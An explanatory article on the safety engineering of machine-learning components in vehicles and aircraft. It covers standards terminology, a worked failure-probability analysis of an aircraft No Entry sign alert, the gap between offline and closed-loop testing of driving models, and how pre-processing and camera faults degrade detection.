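# AI models as parts of a pipeline: the safety of pre-processing, inference and post-processing in safety-critical software

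## Safety functions, trained models and the software around them

Cars, aircraft, trains and medical devices increasingly contain trained machine-learning models, which are mathematical functions that engineers fit to example data instead of writing by hand. In these systems, a sensor measures the world, ordinary software prepares the measurements, the model computes an output, and more ordinary software turns that output into a warning, a brake command or a drug dose. An accident can start at any of these stages, and a well-designed later stage can prevent it.

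Safety engineers therefore assess the whole chain, while model developers mostly assess the model. Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components*, asked 22 practitioners which properties they test or ought to test. Accuracy and closely related properties came up most often, in about 19% of 128 answers, compared with about 6% for response speed. The survey was small, but the same team also sorted 80 groups of software qualities by where engineers can test them, and placed only 44 at the level of the machine-learning component. For example, engineers have to run the whole system to test whether a program can share a computer with other programs without disturbing them.

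### Hazards and failure targets

International standards bodies define harm as injury to people or damage to their health, to property or to the environment. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm. A car that does not brake for a person in its lane is in a hazardous state even if the person jumps clear.

The term "safety function" has a narrow and a wide sense. ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence* (TR 5469, 2024) takes the narrow sense from IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety equipment, which defines a safety function as one "intended to achieve or maintain a safe state" in the face of a specific hazardous event. An emergency stop fits that definition, but the steering of an automated car does not, even though its failure can kill. In the wide sense, a safety function is any function that exists to prevent harm or whose failure can lead to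 harm. This sense suits AI better. ISO's specification for cars, *Road vehicles* (PAS 8800, 2024), covers both AI that performs "the functionality itself" and AI that serves "as a safety mechanism".

Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and regulators require failures with worse credible outcomes to be rarer. The permitted probability, per hour of operation or per use, is the failure target. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) quotes the American aviation target for failures of "minor" severity, which is 10⁻³ per flight hour, or one failure in a thousand hours on average. Such failures slightly reduce safety margins, cause passengers some discomfort or add a little to the crew's workload.

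The severity of a model's failures depends on how the system uses its output, so nobody can judge a model safe enough before knowing that use. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) describes a neural network that finds and reads airport signs in camera images. When the system only shows the signs to a pilot, who keeps watching the runway and controls the aircraft, its failures have minor effects. In a variant for fully autonomous taxiing, the sign data feed directly into the control of the aircraft, and the system can need development assurance level B or A, where A requires the most rigorous development process.

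### An aircraft braking system from end to end

Pai's own example shows every part of the chain. It is an emergency braking system for taxiing aircraft, which Pai, an engineer at NASA's Ames Research Center, adapted from the design that Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System*, had assessed a year earlier. Airports mark restricted areas with No Entry signs. An aircraft that passes one may enter a taxiway against its permitted direction, or leave the taxiways altogether and roll onto a road. The system warns the crew as the aircraft comes near such a sign. It can also apply the brakes, but Pai analyses only the warning, which takes six steps:

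1. A camera on the aircraft looks forward and sends a video signal to the pre-processing. Everything downstream depends on a camera that works, stays calibrated and sits firmly in its mount.
2. The pre-processing turns the video into a sequence of images in the form that the network received in training. The sign detector depends on that match. It also depends on images that arrive uncorrupted and in the right order, and on pre-processing that adds nothing to them.
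3. The sign detector, a deep convolutional neural network running on the aircraft's hardware, passes on one answer per image: detection or no detection. The next step depends on answers that are right often enough, and on a scene without other objects that resemble a No Entry sign.
4. Detection confirmation collects twelve successive answers. If at least six of them are detections, in any order, it passes on a single confirmed sign. The braking controller gets no image and no count, so it depends entirely on this yes or no.
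5. The braking controller decides whether to send an alert to the flight warning system or an activation signal to the brakes. The flight warning system depends on the controller's decision logic.
6. The flight warning system alerts the crew. From there the design depends on a pilot who reacts within three seconds.

Pai lists several of these dependencies as assumptions of the analysis. These assumptions keep the mathematics manageable, but any of them could be false for a real aircraft.

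The number twelve comes from the time available. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, about 15.4 metres per second, can decelerate at 6 metres per second squared, and must detect the sign from at most 85 metres away. Pai does not repeat the derivation, but rough arithmetic gives a similar figure. The aircraft travels 46 metres during the pilot's three seconds and another 20 while braking, which leaves some 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, for detection. To produce twelve answers in that time, the detector must run at about ten per second. A detector half as fast cannot produce them in time, however accurate it is.

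The *model* is the trained mathematical function alone, from prepared input to raw output. In Pai's notation it is a mapping *f*: *X* → *Y*, where *X* is the set of possible images and *Y* the set of possible responses. *Inference* is one execution of that function on one input. The *AI component* is the model plus the pre-processing and post-processing it needs to run. In the braking system, this component covers steps 2 to 4. The *path* is everything between the physical world and the action, from the sensor through the software to the actuator (the brake, valve or motor that performs the action). The whole system contains the path and whatever else the safety function needs, which in the braking system is the crew.

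A *channel* is one complete route from a sensor to a decision, and it can fail as a whole. The braking system has only one. Pai calls a single channel the weakest arrangement for both reliability and safety, because the loss or malfunction of any element compromises the whole system. A second camera with its own detector would add a second channel.

The failure target for the braking system is lenient because the alert is only a backup for pilots, who look out for No Entry signs themselves but may be distracted. Dmitriev and colleagues therefore rated a failure of the alert as minor, which gives the target of 10⁻³ per flight hour. The share of this allowance for missed signs is 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. Assuming that an average flight meets two signs, the limit is 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation, so the component may fail to confirm a sign once in 5,000 times. These numbers come from a worked example,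 not a certified aircraft, and Pai notes that other budgets would change the resulting requirements but not the method. The target applies to the confirmed sign in step 4 and not directly to single images, in which the network is permitted to miss signs far more often.

### Three ways for the alert to fail

Suppose the aircraft approaches a No Entry sign and the crew hears nothing.

The cause may be a random hardware fault, such as a memory cell in the braking controller that flips and erases the confirmed sign. The fault is not part of the design, and another controller of the same design will probably not have it on the same day. Engineers can estimate how often such faults occur and add redundant parts until the rate is low enough.

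The cause may also be a systematic software error. For example, a programmer may have written "more than six" where the requirement was "at least six". Every aircraft with that software then rejects every sequence with exactly six detections, and so does a spare computer running the same code. ISO/IEC define a systematic failure as one "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause". Only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the documentation can remove that cause.

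In the third case, the code does what its designers intended, but low sun behind the sign washes out the image, and the network returns no detection in eight of the twelve images. This is a functional insufficiency, a dangerous limit of a design that works as built. It fits badly into the field's older vocabulary. Egawa and Mariani (2022), in *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, define a fault as an abnormal condition, an error as a discrepancy between a computed value and the correct one, and a failure as the loss of a required function or its operation in any way other than required. The missed sign is an error and leads to a failure, but there is no abnormal condition to count as the fault.

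ISO/PAS 8800 treats malfunctions and insufficiencies separately. Its scope includes "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors", and it builds on two existing car standards, ISO 26262 for malfunctions and ISO 21448 for insufficiencies.

Aviation has traditionally assigned hardware a failure probability and software a level of development rigour, with no probability. A trained model doesn't fit neatly into either category. If it no longer learns in use, it gives the same answer to the same image every time, so its mistakes look systematic. Pai nevertheless assigns it a probability of failure, equal to the combined frequency of all the inputs it gets wrong, because chance determines which images it receives at the airport. Pai's fault tree, a diagram of how smaller failures combine into a larger one, therefore lists insufficient performance of the component alongside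 random hardware failures. Pai leaves ordinary programming errors out of the calculation, as aviation practice prescribes.

Pai acknowledges the departure from convention, and the argument for it seems sound, but the probability holds only for a stable mix of inputs. It changes if the same aircraft, with unchanged software, operates at an airport where the sun is lower or the signs are dirtier.

The distinction also affects what an analyst looks for. According to Pai, the earlier assessment treated a missing alert as the same thing as losing the alert function. Pai objects that an alert can fail to appear while the braking system and the flight warning system are both working. In the low-sun case, a self-test of the electronics would pass, and the crew would have no sign that anything was wrong.

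### How four documents name the parts

Anyone who reads across the literature meets the same machinery under different names. The table gives each document's own words.

| Document | The trained function | The part that contains it | The whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO, PAS 8800 | "trained AI model" | "AI elements of the system (referred to as AI systems)" | "on-board vehicle systems" |
| ISO/IEC, TR 5469 | "AI model" | "AI system", in three stages: "data acquisition", "knowledge induction", "processing and generation of outputs" | "safety-related system" |
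| Pai | "machine learnt model" | "machine learnt component", with pre- and post-processing "when appropriate" | "aircraft emergency braking system" |
| Lewis and colleagues | "Trained Model (or Pre-Trained Model)" | "ML Component": a "Data Pipeline", the model and, "optionally", post-processing | "ML-Enabled System" |

The wording of the three stages comes from the slides in which Egawa and Mariani presented the 2022 draft of TR 5469. The stages follow the making and use of a model and do not divide the running software into parts. Knowledge induction, which includes training, is finished before the aircraft flies. Detection confirmation would presumably fall under the last stage, together with inference, so the stage names alone do not separate the model from the code that processes its output. However, the slides list performance criteria per pixel, per image and per sequence, and detection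 confirmation adds the step from one image to a sequence of twelve.

"AI system" is the easiest term to misread. In PAS 8800 it means an element inside the vehicle, so a manufacturer can truthfully say it tested "the AI system" even if the tests never involved the brakes. The terms may change again, because ISO's *Road Vehicles* project has begun work on a full standard whose first part will define them.

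The accounts by Pai and by Lewis and colleagues look the most alike, but they differ on post-processing. In Lewis and colleagues' account, post-processing translates the model's output into the data format that the next program requires, whereas in Pai's it decides whether there is a sign.

### Does a threshold belong to the model?

A network like the sign detector typically produces a score between 0 and 1 for each possible sign. A line of code then compares the score with a fixed threshold, such as 0.5, and reports a detection if the score is higher. Is that comparison part of the model?

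By the definition above, the threshold is post-processing and not part of the trained model, even where a development tool packs it into the same file as the network. The network outputs a score, the comparison with the threshold turns that score into a decision, and an engineer can change the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 without retraining anything. But the detector has no miss rate until somebody has chosen a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the detector miss fewer signs and raise more false alarms, so two teams can correctly report different miss rates for the same network. The accuracy attributed to a model is therefore often the accuracy of the model plus one piece of post-processing. This applies to Pai's sign detector, which already passes on detections and non-detections, so any comparison with a threshold has happened inside it.

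Detection confirmation is harder to place, and it belongs to a different component in each version of the braking system. Pai describes an earlier design with no pre-processing, in which the machine-learning component was the sign detector alone. The braking controller handled confirmation, which was called "tracking". Pai moved confirmation into the machine-learning component, arguing that it is too closely coupled to sign detection to separate the two.

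Both versions can produce the same alert from the same video, but the boundary determines what a supplier of the component has to deliver and prove. With the earlier boundary, the supplier delivers answers for single images, and the controller's engineers choose how many detections confirm a sign (Dmitriev and colleagues chose five). With Pai's boundary, the supplier delivers a confirmed sign, chooses that number itself (six), and has to show that the component misses no more than one sign in 5,000. Pai's requirements allow a 10% miss rate for single images, but a test report that gave the same rate for confirmed signs would be alarming.

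## From accuracy per image to the probability of a dangerous failure

A network that misses the sign in one image out of ten can still meet Pai's limit of one missed sign in 5,000, because six detections among twelve images are enough to confirm a sign. But this works only if the misses are spread out, and an accuracy figure doesn't show whether they are.

Accuracy is an average over a test set. A tester runs the model on labelled examples and divides the number of correct answers by the number of examples. Each example has the same weight, and the order of the examples does not affect the result.

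Whether errors create a hazard depends on which ones occur, when and in what sequence, and on how the rest of the path handles them. If the detector misses the sign at 85 metres but finds it reliably from 80, the miss does no harm. Seven misses leave the crew without a warning if they all occur in one approach, but have no effect if they are spread over seven approaches. With a confirmation threshold of five detections instead of six, even the approach with seven misses would have produced an alert.

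Error patterns with the same average accuracy can therefore have very different consequences, so accuracy alone does not determine the probability of the hazard. Accuracy is still relevant, but logic alone cannot establish how closely it is related to safety in practice.

### Twelve images with independent misses

Pai models each image as the toss of a biased coin. The network misses the sign with a fixed probability *p*, and a miss in one image makes a miss in the next neither more nor less likely. The number of misses among twelve images then follows the binomial distribution. With confirmation at six or more detections, the component fails when there are seven or more misses:

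P(sign not confirmed) = Σ C(12, *i*) × *p*ⁱ × (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed over *i* = 7 to 12

Here C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to arrange *i* misses among twelve images. For *p* = 0.1, each arrangement of seven misses and five detections has a probability of 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or about 5.9 × 10⁻⁸. The 792 such arrangements give a probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ for exactly seven misses. Eight misses add 3.2 × 10⁻⁶, and nine or more add almost nothing. The sum is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, or one unconfirmed sign in 20,000. The limit is 2 × 10⁻⁴, or one in 5,000, so a detector that finds the sign in only 90% of images meets the target, with a failure probability about a quarter of the limit.

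Pai works backwards from the target to the permitted miss rate. With confirmation at six detections, the sum reaches the target at a miss rate of about 12.4%, and Pai sets the requirement at 10% to keep a margin. For thresholds between five and seven detections, Pai's candidate miss rates run from about 9% to 18%. The accuracy the machine-learning team has to reach therefore depends on a post-processing setting.

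The margin between 10% and 12.4% also determines how many samples the test needs. A measured miss rate differs from the true one by chance, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how likely a large difference is. By this bound, a tester needs at least ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) independent samples to keep the probability of a difference larger than ε below δ. Pai takes δ = 0.001 and sets ε at half the margin, 0.012, which gives 26,393 samples. Halving ε would quadruple the number. Pai calls the bound pessimistic because it holds for any distribution of the data, and notes that other methods could justify smaller samples.

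### Misses that come together

Misses in successive images are correlated. The camera takes twelve images of the same sign in little more than a second, in the same light and through the same lens, so whatever causes a miss in one image will probably still be there in the next.

In the extreme case, the network fails either in all twelve images of an approach or in none. A 10% miss rate then means that the component misses one sign in ten. That probability, 0.1, is 500 times the target. Simple arithmetic gives the results for some other patterns:

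| Miss rate per image | How the misses fall | Signs not confirmed | Target met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Independently | 1 in 20,000 | Yes |
| 10% | Never more than six in one approach | None | Yes |
| 10% | In all twelve images of every tenth approach | 1 in 10 | No |
| 50% | Always in the first six images, when the sign is farthest away | None | Yes |
| 1% | In all twelve images of every hundredth approach | 1 in 100 | No |

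A detector with 50% accuracy can pass while one with 99% accuracy fails. Seven misses are enough to lose a sign, so misses in groups of exactly seven would lose more signs than total failures at the same miss rate. If misses always came in such groups, a 10% miss rate would lose 17% of the signs. For a detector with 90% accuracy, the probability of a missed sign can lie anywhere between 0 and 0.17.

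No real detector fails in so simple a pattern, but a detector can fall short of the target by missing the sign in every image on a very small share of approaches. Suppose the misses are independent in almost every approach, but in a few approaches glare or dirt on the sign makes the detector miss it in all twelve images. The independent misses use up 5 × 10⁻⁵ of the allowance and leave 1.5 × 10⁻⁴. Missing all twelve images in about one approach in 6,700 uses up the rest.

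Those approaches would raise the average miss rate from 10% to about 10.01%. In a test with 26,393 images, each from a different approach, about four of the roughly 2,640 missed images would come from them. The accuracy figure would not distinguish these four from the other misses.

Pai concedes that the images are correlated, which violates the calculation's assumption of independence, but argues that the calculation only sets requirements and does not verify them. Engineers must verify the component with realistic, correlated images against every requirement, including the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ itself. Pai adds that random failure lies between the best case, in which every answer is right, and the worst, in which every answer is wrong. Any component that provably meets the requirements will then also meet the target.

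The defence holds, but it relies entirely on the test of whole sequences. A network that fails throughout every tenth approach meets the 10% requirement but not the target, while one that misses only the six most distant images in each approach meets the target but not the requirement. The per-image figure is a reasonable goal for a design team, but it is weak evidence of safety. Direct evidence takes more testing. By a standard rule of thumb, a tester needs about 15,000 independent approaches with no unconfirmed signs to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 5,000.

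### Four assumptions about the rest of the path

Pai's derivation also rests on four stated assumptions about dependencies along the braking system's path: the camera works, there are no lookalike signs, transmission is error-free and pre-processing does no harm. None of them concerns how accurately the network classifies a properly prepared image. A working camera depends on hardware and maintenance, and the absence of lookalike signs depends on the airport. Error-free transmission depends on cables, memory and communication software, and harmless pre-processing depends on ordinary software and its security. The analysis also leaves out false alarms, which Pai acknowledges makes the requirements too optimistic.

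An accuracy test on a prepared set of images cannot check the camera, transmission or pre-processing that the aircraft will use, because the tester feeds the images straight into the network. A fault in any of these would also tend to make misses occur together, violating the assumption that they are independent. For example, a smeared lens or a wrong conversion step spoils all twelve images of an approach.

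### Steering models in offline and closed-loop tests

Researchers on automated driving have directly compared models' accuracy with their driving behaviour. In an offline test, a model predicts the steering angle for each image in a recording of someone else's driving, and the tester measures how far each prediction is from the recorded angle. In a closed-loop test, also called an online test, the model steers the car, and the car's new position determines the next image, so errors can accumulate.

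An early comparison found only a weak relation between a model's steering error and how well it drove. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 steering models with different data, architectures and training methods, and tested them in CARLA, a driving simulator with other vehicles and pedestrians. In a town and weather absent from the training data, the absolute correlation between average squared steering error and the share of completed trips was only 0.39, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one.

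The team calculated this figure after discarding the half of the models with the worst offline scores. That step tends to lower a correlation, but a developer would be least likely to use the discarded models.

Two of the models had similar prediction errors, but one completed most trials and the other crashed in every one, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. According to Codevilla and colleagues, averages can mislead here because random errors make a car weave slightly around its course, whereas a persistent error to one side ends in a crash. The twelve images illustrate the same problem. However, a metric that added up the errors over successive moments predicted driving performance no better than the plain absolute error, so the experiment does not show that persistent errors account for most of the gap.

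Other changes to the offline test helped more. A metric that ignored small errors and scored only whether the model steered left, right or straight on reached a correlation of 0.65. Using recordings from three cameras instead of one raised the correlation for the plain squared error to 0.77. The two extra cameras pointed to the sides, so they provided views away from the expert's course, which a model has to cope with after a mistake.

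Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, asked how often offline and closed-loop tests give different results for the same scenario. They ran three public steering networks through 90 simulated scenarios with varied roads, weather and traffic. A network passed the offline test if its average steering error stayed below 2.5 degrees, and the closed-loop test if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane's centre. They matched the two limits by calculating that, at 30 km/h, a steering error of about 2.5 degrees takes a car one metre off course in 2.7 seconds.

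The offline and closed-loop verdicts differed in 45.5%, 63.3% and 60.0% of the scenarios for the three networks. In 150 of the 152 disagreements, the network passed offline and failed in the closed loop. In one scenario, the steering error stayed below one degree in every image, but the errors accumulated until the car was more than 1.5 metres from the centre of the lane.

These percentages need some caution because they depend on the networks and scenarios tested. Each of the three networks failed the closed-loop test in at least 72 of the 90 scenarios, so an offline test that failed them in every scenario would have agreed with the closed-loop test more often than the actual offline test did. In an earlier round of the work, *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), the offline and closed-loop verdicts on one of the same networks differed in only 34% of 50 scenarios,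 compared with 63.3% in the later round.

The rank correlation between steering error and lane departure is better evidence because it does not depend on a pass mark. It was below 0.5 for all three networks. Ul Haq and colleagues also looked for conditions, such as a type of road or weather, under which offline testing alone would be enough. They found no rule that predicted agreement with more than 71% accuracy.

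The gap remains with more recent networks and harder routes. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, tested 82 variants of a driving model on 36 simulated routes averaging 1.5 kilometres. Some variants used only a camera, and others added lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The team scored driving by the share of the route completed, with deductions for collisions and traffic offences. The left-right-straight metric, which had reached a correlation of 0.65 in the 2018 experiment, had a correlation of only 0.22 with this score. The correlation for another 2018 metric, which counts errors that are large relative to the correct steering angle, fell from 0.64 to 0.56.

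Aich and colleagues point out that recorded driving is almost entirely uneventful, so an average over it mostly covers moments when nothing could have gone wrong. They cite work by Li and colleagues in which a simple model with no camera input was competitive on a leaderboard of offline scores.

### Scores that weigh errors by their consequences

An offline score counts a one-metre error to the left the same as a one-metre error to the right, even if there is another car on the right. Researchers have therefore designed task-aware metrics, which give more weight to errors that matter for the system's task.

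One approach is to judge a detector by its effect on the planner, the software that chooses the vehicle's course. A missed car matters more in the lane ahead, where it changes the plan a great deal, than behind a barrier, where it may not change the plan at all. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) introduced such a metric for three-dimensional object detection. When online workers judged the quality of different detection results for the same scene, they agreed with the new metric significantly more often than with existing ones. This supports weighing errors by their consequences, but the study compared the metric with human opinion, not with collisions.

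The score now depends on a second piece of software, the planner. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) warns that the same detections can receive different scores under different planners, so scores are comparable only if the planner is the same. The planner also needs thorough verification before anyone uses it to score detections. This dependence on the planner is inconvenient for a supplier that sells one detector to several manufacturers, because no single score holds in every car, but the detector's safety also varies from car to car.

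Aich and colleagues don't use the planner. They weight each error by the model's uncertainty, on the idea that accidents tend to happen where the model is unsure. To measure uncertainty, they run the network several times on the same input with random parts switched off and see how much the outputs vary. On the simulated routes, this metric had a correlation of 0.69 with the driving score, compared with 0.61 for the best older metric. Measuring uncertainty with several separate networks instead raised the correlation to 0.80.

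It also did better than NAVSIM, a benchmark that simulates a few seconds of driving from real recordings and checks for collisions and progress. In NAVSIM, other road users do not react to the tested car, and Aich and colleagues suggest that this explains the benchmark's weaker result.

These improvements help a developer choose between models, but they are not sufficient evidence of safety, because a correlation of 0.69 leaves about half of the variation in driving scores unexplained. The advantage was also less consistent outside the simulator. When the team drove a small radio-controlled vehicle along a pedestrian walkway, the plain average error predicted the driving score better than the uncertainty-weighted version.

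### Stop signs that the detector misses

In the steering experiments, the closed-loop results were mostly worse than the offline scores would have led one to expect, but a path can also be safer than its model. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) examined printed patterns that earlier researchers had designed to make detectors overlook stop signs. They filmed the altered signs from a real road in nine distance bands between 45 and 4 metres, and measured how often each of four detectors missed them. The average miss rate ranged from 5% to 71%, depending on the attack and the detector.

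The team then simulated a car with software for tracking, planning and control, and randomly deleted detections at the measured rates. They drove it towards a stop sign at 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour, ten times for each combination. The car never overran the stop line.

Distance explains much of this. In five of the nine distance bands behind the 71% figure, the detector could not find even an unaltered sign, so the attack changed nothing. Between 5 and 10 metres, the detector still found the altered sign in 90% of the images. In another combination, the car needed about 15 metres to stop from 30 miles per hour, and the detector found the altered sign in 90.4% of images taken from 15 to 20 metres away. The tracking software, which keeps an object on record through short gaps in detection, had registered the sign before the car had to brake.

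The result has two weaknesses. Wang and colleagues drew the misses at random for each frame, the same simplification Pai makes. The tracker gives up an object only after several misses in a row, so clustered misses would be more likely to make it lose one. The result also rests on only ten runs. Even if the true violation rate were 20%, ten runs would contain no violation about one time in nine.

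In the same experiments, Wang and colleagues redesigned the attacks to cause misses at the distances where a miss affects braking. In one case, a first change to the pattern raised the average miss rate only from 71% to 74%, but the violation rate at 25 miles per hour rose from 0% to 90%. The new pattern produced fewer misses in the last metre of the filmed range, where they no longer mattered, and many more between 10 and 20 metres. With the complete redesign, the violation rate averaged around 70% across the attacks and speeds in the comparison.

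Changes outside the detector had effects of similar size. For one of the original attacks at 35 miles per hour, a car braking at 3.4 metres per second squared overran the line in 20% of runs with one tracker setting and in 50% with another. When it braked at 6 metres per second squared, it stopped in time with both settings. The detector and its miss rates were the same in all four cases.

One of the original attacks, a T-shirt printed with a pattern that makes detectors miss its wearer, did lead to collisions, in 47% of runs on average. With one detector, the simulated car hit the pedestrian in none of the runs at 25 miles per hour, 10% at 30 and 60% at 35. A faster car has to begin braking farther away, where this detector missed the pedestrian more often.

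### Would a sufficiently accurate model make the rest unimportant?

One might object that these problems affect only mediocre models, because a detector that almost never misses cannot miss seven times in twelve images, however strongly its errors are correlated.

The objection is arithmetically correct. Since the braking component loses a sign only after seven misses, the share of lost signs cannot exceed 12/7 of the miss rate per image. A miss rate below about one in 8,600 would therefore meet the target whatever the pattern of misses. That corresponds to an accuracy of about 99.99% instead of 90%, for an alert whose failure counts as minor. Functions whose failure could kill have much stricter targets and therefore need even higher accuracy.

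The accuracy would also have to hold for the images the network receives in service, so Pai's four assumptions matter here too. If the camera slips in its mount and films the tarmac, even a perfect sign detector will correctly report no sign, and the crew will get no warning.

The bound of 12/7 applies only to a path that counts misses against a threshold. Where errors accumulate, as in steering, a car can leave its lane even if the model is nearly right in every image. This happened in a simulation by Ul Haq and colleagues, where the model's errors were below one degree.

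Higher accuracy is still worth having, but its value depends on which cases improve. For the simulated car at the stop sign, better detection at 40 metres would raise average accuracy but would not change the outcome at 25 miles per hour. Better detection between 10 and 20 metres could prevent a violation. At higher speeds, stronger braking with the same detector could also prevent one.

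## Pre-processing: how sensor data become model input

Every step between the lens and the network changes the data, and some steps discard information that no later stage can restore. Pai's calculation for the taxiing aircraft, however, assumes that pre-processing does not degrade the images.

### From light to pixel values

A camera does much of this work itself. Ceccarelli and Secci (2020), in *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, divide it into a lens, a body, a colour filter, an image sensor and an image signal processor, the chip that turns the sensor's raw readings into a picture. Further software then fits the picture to the model. The order varies, but a typical chain has seven steps:

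| Step | What happens | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | The sensor collects light for a set time | Detail in areas too bright or too dark for the sensor's range |
| Demosaicing | Each pixel sits behind a red, green or blue filter, and software fills in the other two colours | Fine colour detail, since two of every three colour values are estimates from neighbouring pixels |
| Colour conversion | Software changes the format that stores the colours | More colour detail, if the new format stores colour at a lower resolution |
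| Lens correction | Software straightens lines that the lens has bent | Some sharpness, and often a strip at the edge |
| Cropping | Software cuts out one part of the image | Everything outside that part |
| Resizing | Software shrinks the image to the size the model takes | Small and distant objects |
| Normalisation | Software rescales the pixel values, for example from 0–255 to a range from −1 to 1 | Almost nothing, if the scale is right |

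How much information pre-processing discards depends on its design. A sensor that records 14 bits per reading distinguishes 16,384 levels of brightness, but an ordinary 8-bit image has 256, so on average 64 of the original levels become one. *SysNoise* (2023), a benchmark of differences between training and deployment software, describes NV12, a colour format that many hardware decoders use because it needs only 12 bits per pixel, compared with 24 for a standard red-green-blue image. Converting NV12 back to red-green-blue does not reproduce the original image exactly.

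Shrinking an image affects distant objects most, because they already cover few pixels. If the aircraft's camera has 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree field of view, a 75-centimetre-wide sign appears about 15 pixels wide at 85 metres, the far end of Pai's detection range. Shrinking the image to 640 pixels across reduces the sign's width to about five pixels.

The resizing method also determines which original pixels affect the model's input. Nearest-neighbour resizing copies one original pixel for each new one and ignores the rest. Shrinking an image from 2,000 by 2,000 pixels to 200 by 200 this way uses 40,000 of the four million pixels, or 1%. In an image-scaling attack, an attacker alters only that 1%, which can make the small image show something entirely different while the large one looks nearly unchanged to a person. Someone who has inspected the original image has therefore not necessarily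 seen what the model receives. Area averaging makes this attack much harder because every original pixel contributes to the result.

### From echoes to points

A lidar measures a cloud of points, each with a direction and a distance. Software usually removes weak or isolated points first, because rain, dust and stray reflections produce them. But a thin pole or a distant pedestrian may also return only a few points, and a strict filter removes those as well. Similarly, many driver-assistance systems have ignored radar echoes from stationary objects, because bridges and roadside signs return so many of them, but this also discards echoes from stopped cars.

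The software often merges several scans to get a denser point cloud. It can correct for the vehicle's own movement, but not for the movement of other road users unless their motion is already known. Five scans at ten per second span 0.4 seconds. A car travelling at 20 metres per second moves eight metres in that time, so its points are spread along that distance in the merged cloud.

Next, the software converts each point from the sensor's coordinates to the vehicle's:

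*p*′ = *Rp* + *t*

Here *p* is the point's position relative to the sensor, the rotation *R* describes which way the sensor faces, and the shift *t* describes where the sensor is mounted on the vehicle. This step loses no information, but *R* and *t* come from calibration, and an error in either moves every point.

Each scan also needs a time stamp. A spinning lidar measures its points one after another, often over a tenth of a second per turn, so a single stamp is wrong for most of them. In the driving dataset *CATS-V2V* (2025), matching camera and lidar frames by time stamp alone left an object's camera and lidar positions an average of 61.5 pixels apart in the image. Giving each object the average time of its own points and matching it with the camera frame nearest in time reduced the gap only to 49.8 pixels.

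### Four causes of bad input

A red No Entry sign can be missed or misplaced even when the sign detector is sound, because of problems with the data it receives. The sensor may be the cause, for example if a scratch on the lens hides part of the sign. An error in the pre-processing code may swap the red and blue channels, so that the network receives a blue sign. Even if neither the camera nor the code is faulty, there may be a mismatch between training and deployment, for example if the training team shrank its images with one method and the aircraft's software uses another. Finally, the image may be perfect but misaligned because the software has the wrong position or time for it, so a correctly detected sign appears in the wrong place.

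The distinction affects how engineers repair the fault. Replacing the lens will not fix swapped channels, and reviewing only the aircraft's code will not reveal a mismatch, because the code does what its programmers intended.

*ML-EXray* (Qiu, Vavelidou and colleagues, 2021) points out that common image networks differ in the input they take. One needs pixel values from −1 to 1, another needs values from 0 to 1, and a third needs blue before red. If a program gives the first network values from 0 to 1, this is a coding error if somebody wrote down the required range, and a mismatch if nobody did. Such details often get lost between the people who train a model and those who build the product.

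### Failed cameras and changed settings

Ceccarelli and Secci imitated camera failures in real street images and ran six car detectors on 130 variants of them. They measured the detectors by average precision, which combines misses and false alarms into one score from 0 to 100. The four detectors that used a single camera scored 86 to 89 on clean images.

How much a failure harmed detection had little to do with how disturbing a person would find it. Even with 500 dead pixels, no detector's score fell by more than about four points, and most simulated dirt did little harm. But removing the colour information brought the scores of all four single-camera detectors below 10. Uncorrected chromatic aberration, which puts coloured fringes around objects, reduced their scores to between 1 and 56, depending on the detector and the strength of the effect. The failures were artificial, and their ranking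 depends on the strengths Ceccarelli and Secci chose.

They also injected 17 camera failures into a simulated car that steered by camera, running 150 trips for each failure and 150 with clean images. The car collided four times when the images were clean and five times when one pixel was dead. With completely black images, it still finished some trips by driving straight ahead on a clear, straight road, so a finished trip is weak evidence that the camera was working.

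Mild image degradation can be tolerable. *Raw Imagery Impacting Your AI* (2026) tested three ship detectors on simulated overhead images of varying resolution, sharpness and noise, and found no sudden breakdown under small to moderate changes. But the effects were non-linear and differed between detectors, so an engineer cannot assume that every improvement in image quality improves detection. The study included no statistical analysis of how much its results vary by chance.

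A camera's settings can affect a detector's output even when the camera works correctly. For *PaniCar* (2025), researchers filmed a parked car with flashing emergency lights in the dark, using seven light-sensitivity settings from ISO 300 to ISO 3200. The detector's confidence fluctuated less at the higher settings. The experiment used only one car and one phone camera, so it is too small to recommend a setting, but a supplier that changes the exposure settings should not assume that earlier test results still apply.

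### Errors and mismatches in software

Qiu and colleagues ran image classifiers on mobile phones and introduced one pre-processing error at a time. Accuracy fell by 1–3% with a different resizing method, 7–19% with swapped colour channels, up to 20% with the wrong range of pixel values, and 21–39% with the image rotated by 90 degrees. None of these errors stops the program or produces a warning. With the wrong pixel range, the image just looks washed out, and the network still recognises enough objects that a developer could blame the model instead of the pre-processing.

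*SysNoise* covers subtler differences, between methods that are all in normal use. It reports tests of more than 20 networks that were trained with one set of image software and then run with others. ResNet-50, a widely used classifier with 76.4% accuracy, lost about one percentage point when a different program decoded the image files. It lost 0.8 points on average with other resizing methods, 1.7 with the worst of them, and 0.1 with a colour conversion. A tiny network for microcontrollers lost 9.3 points with the worst resizing method. The benchmark's most striking totals, losses of around ten points, also include the effects of changes to the model's execution and, for detectors, to post-processing.

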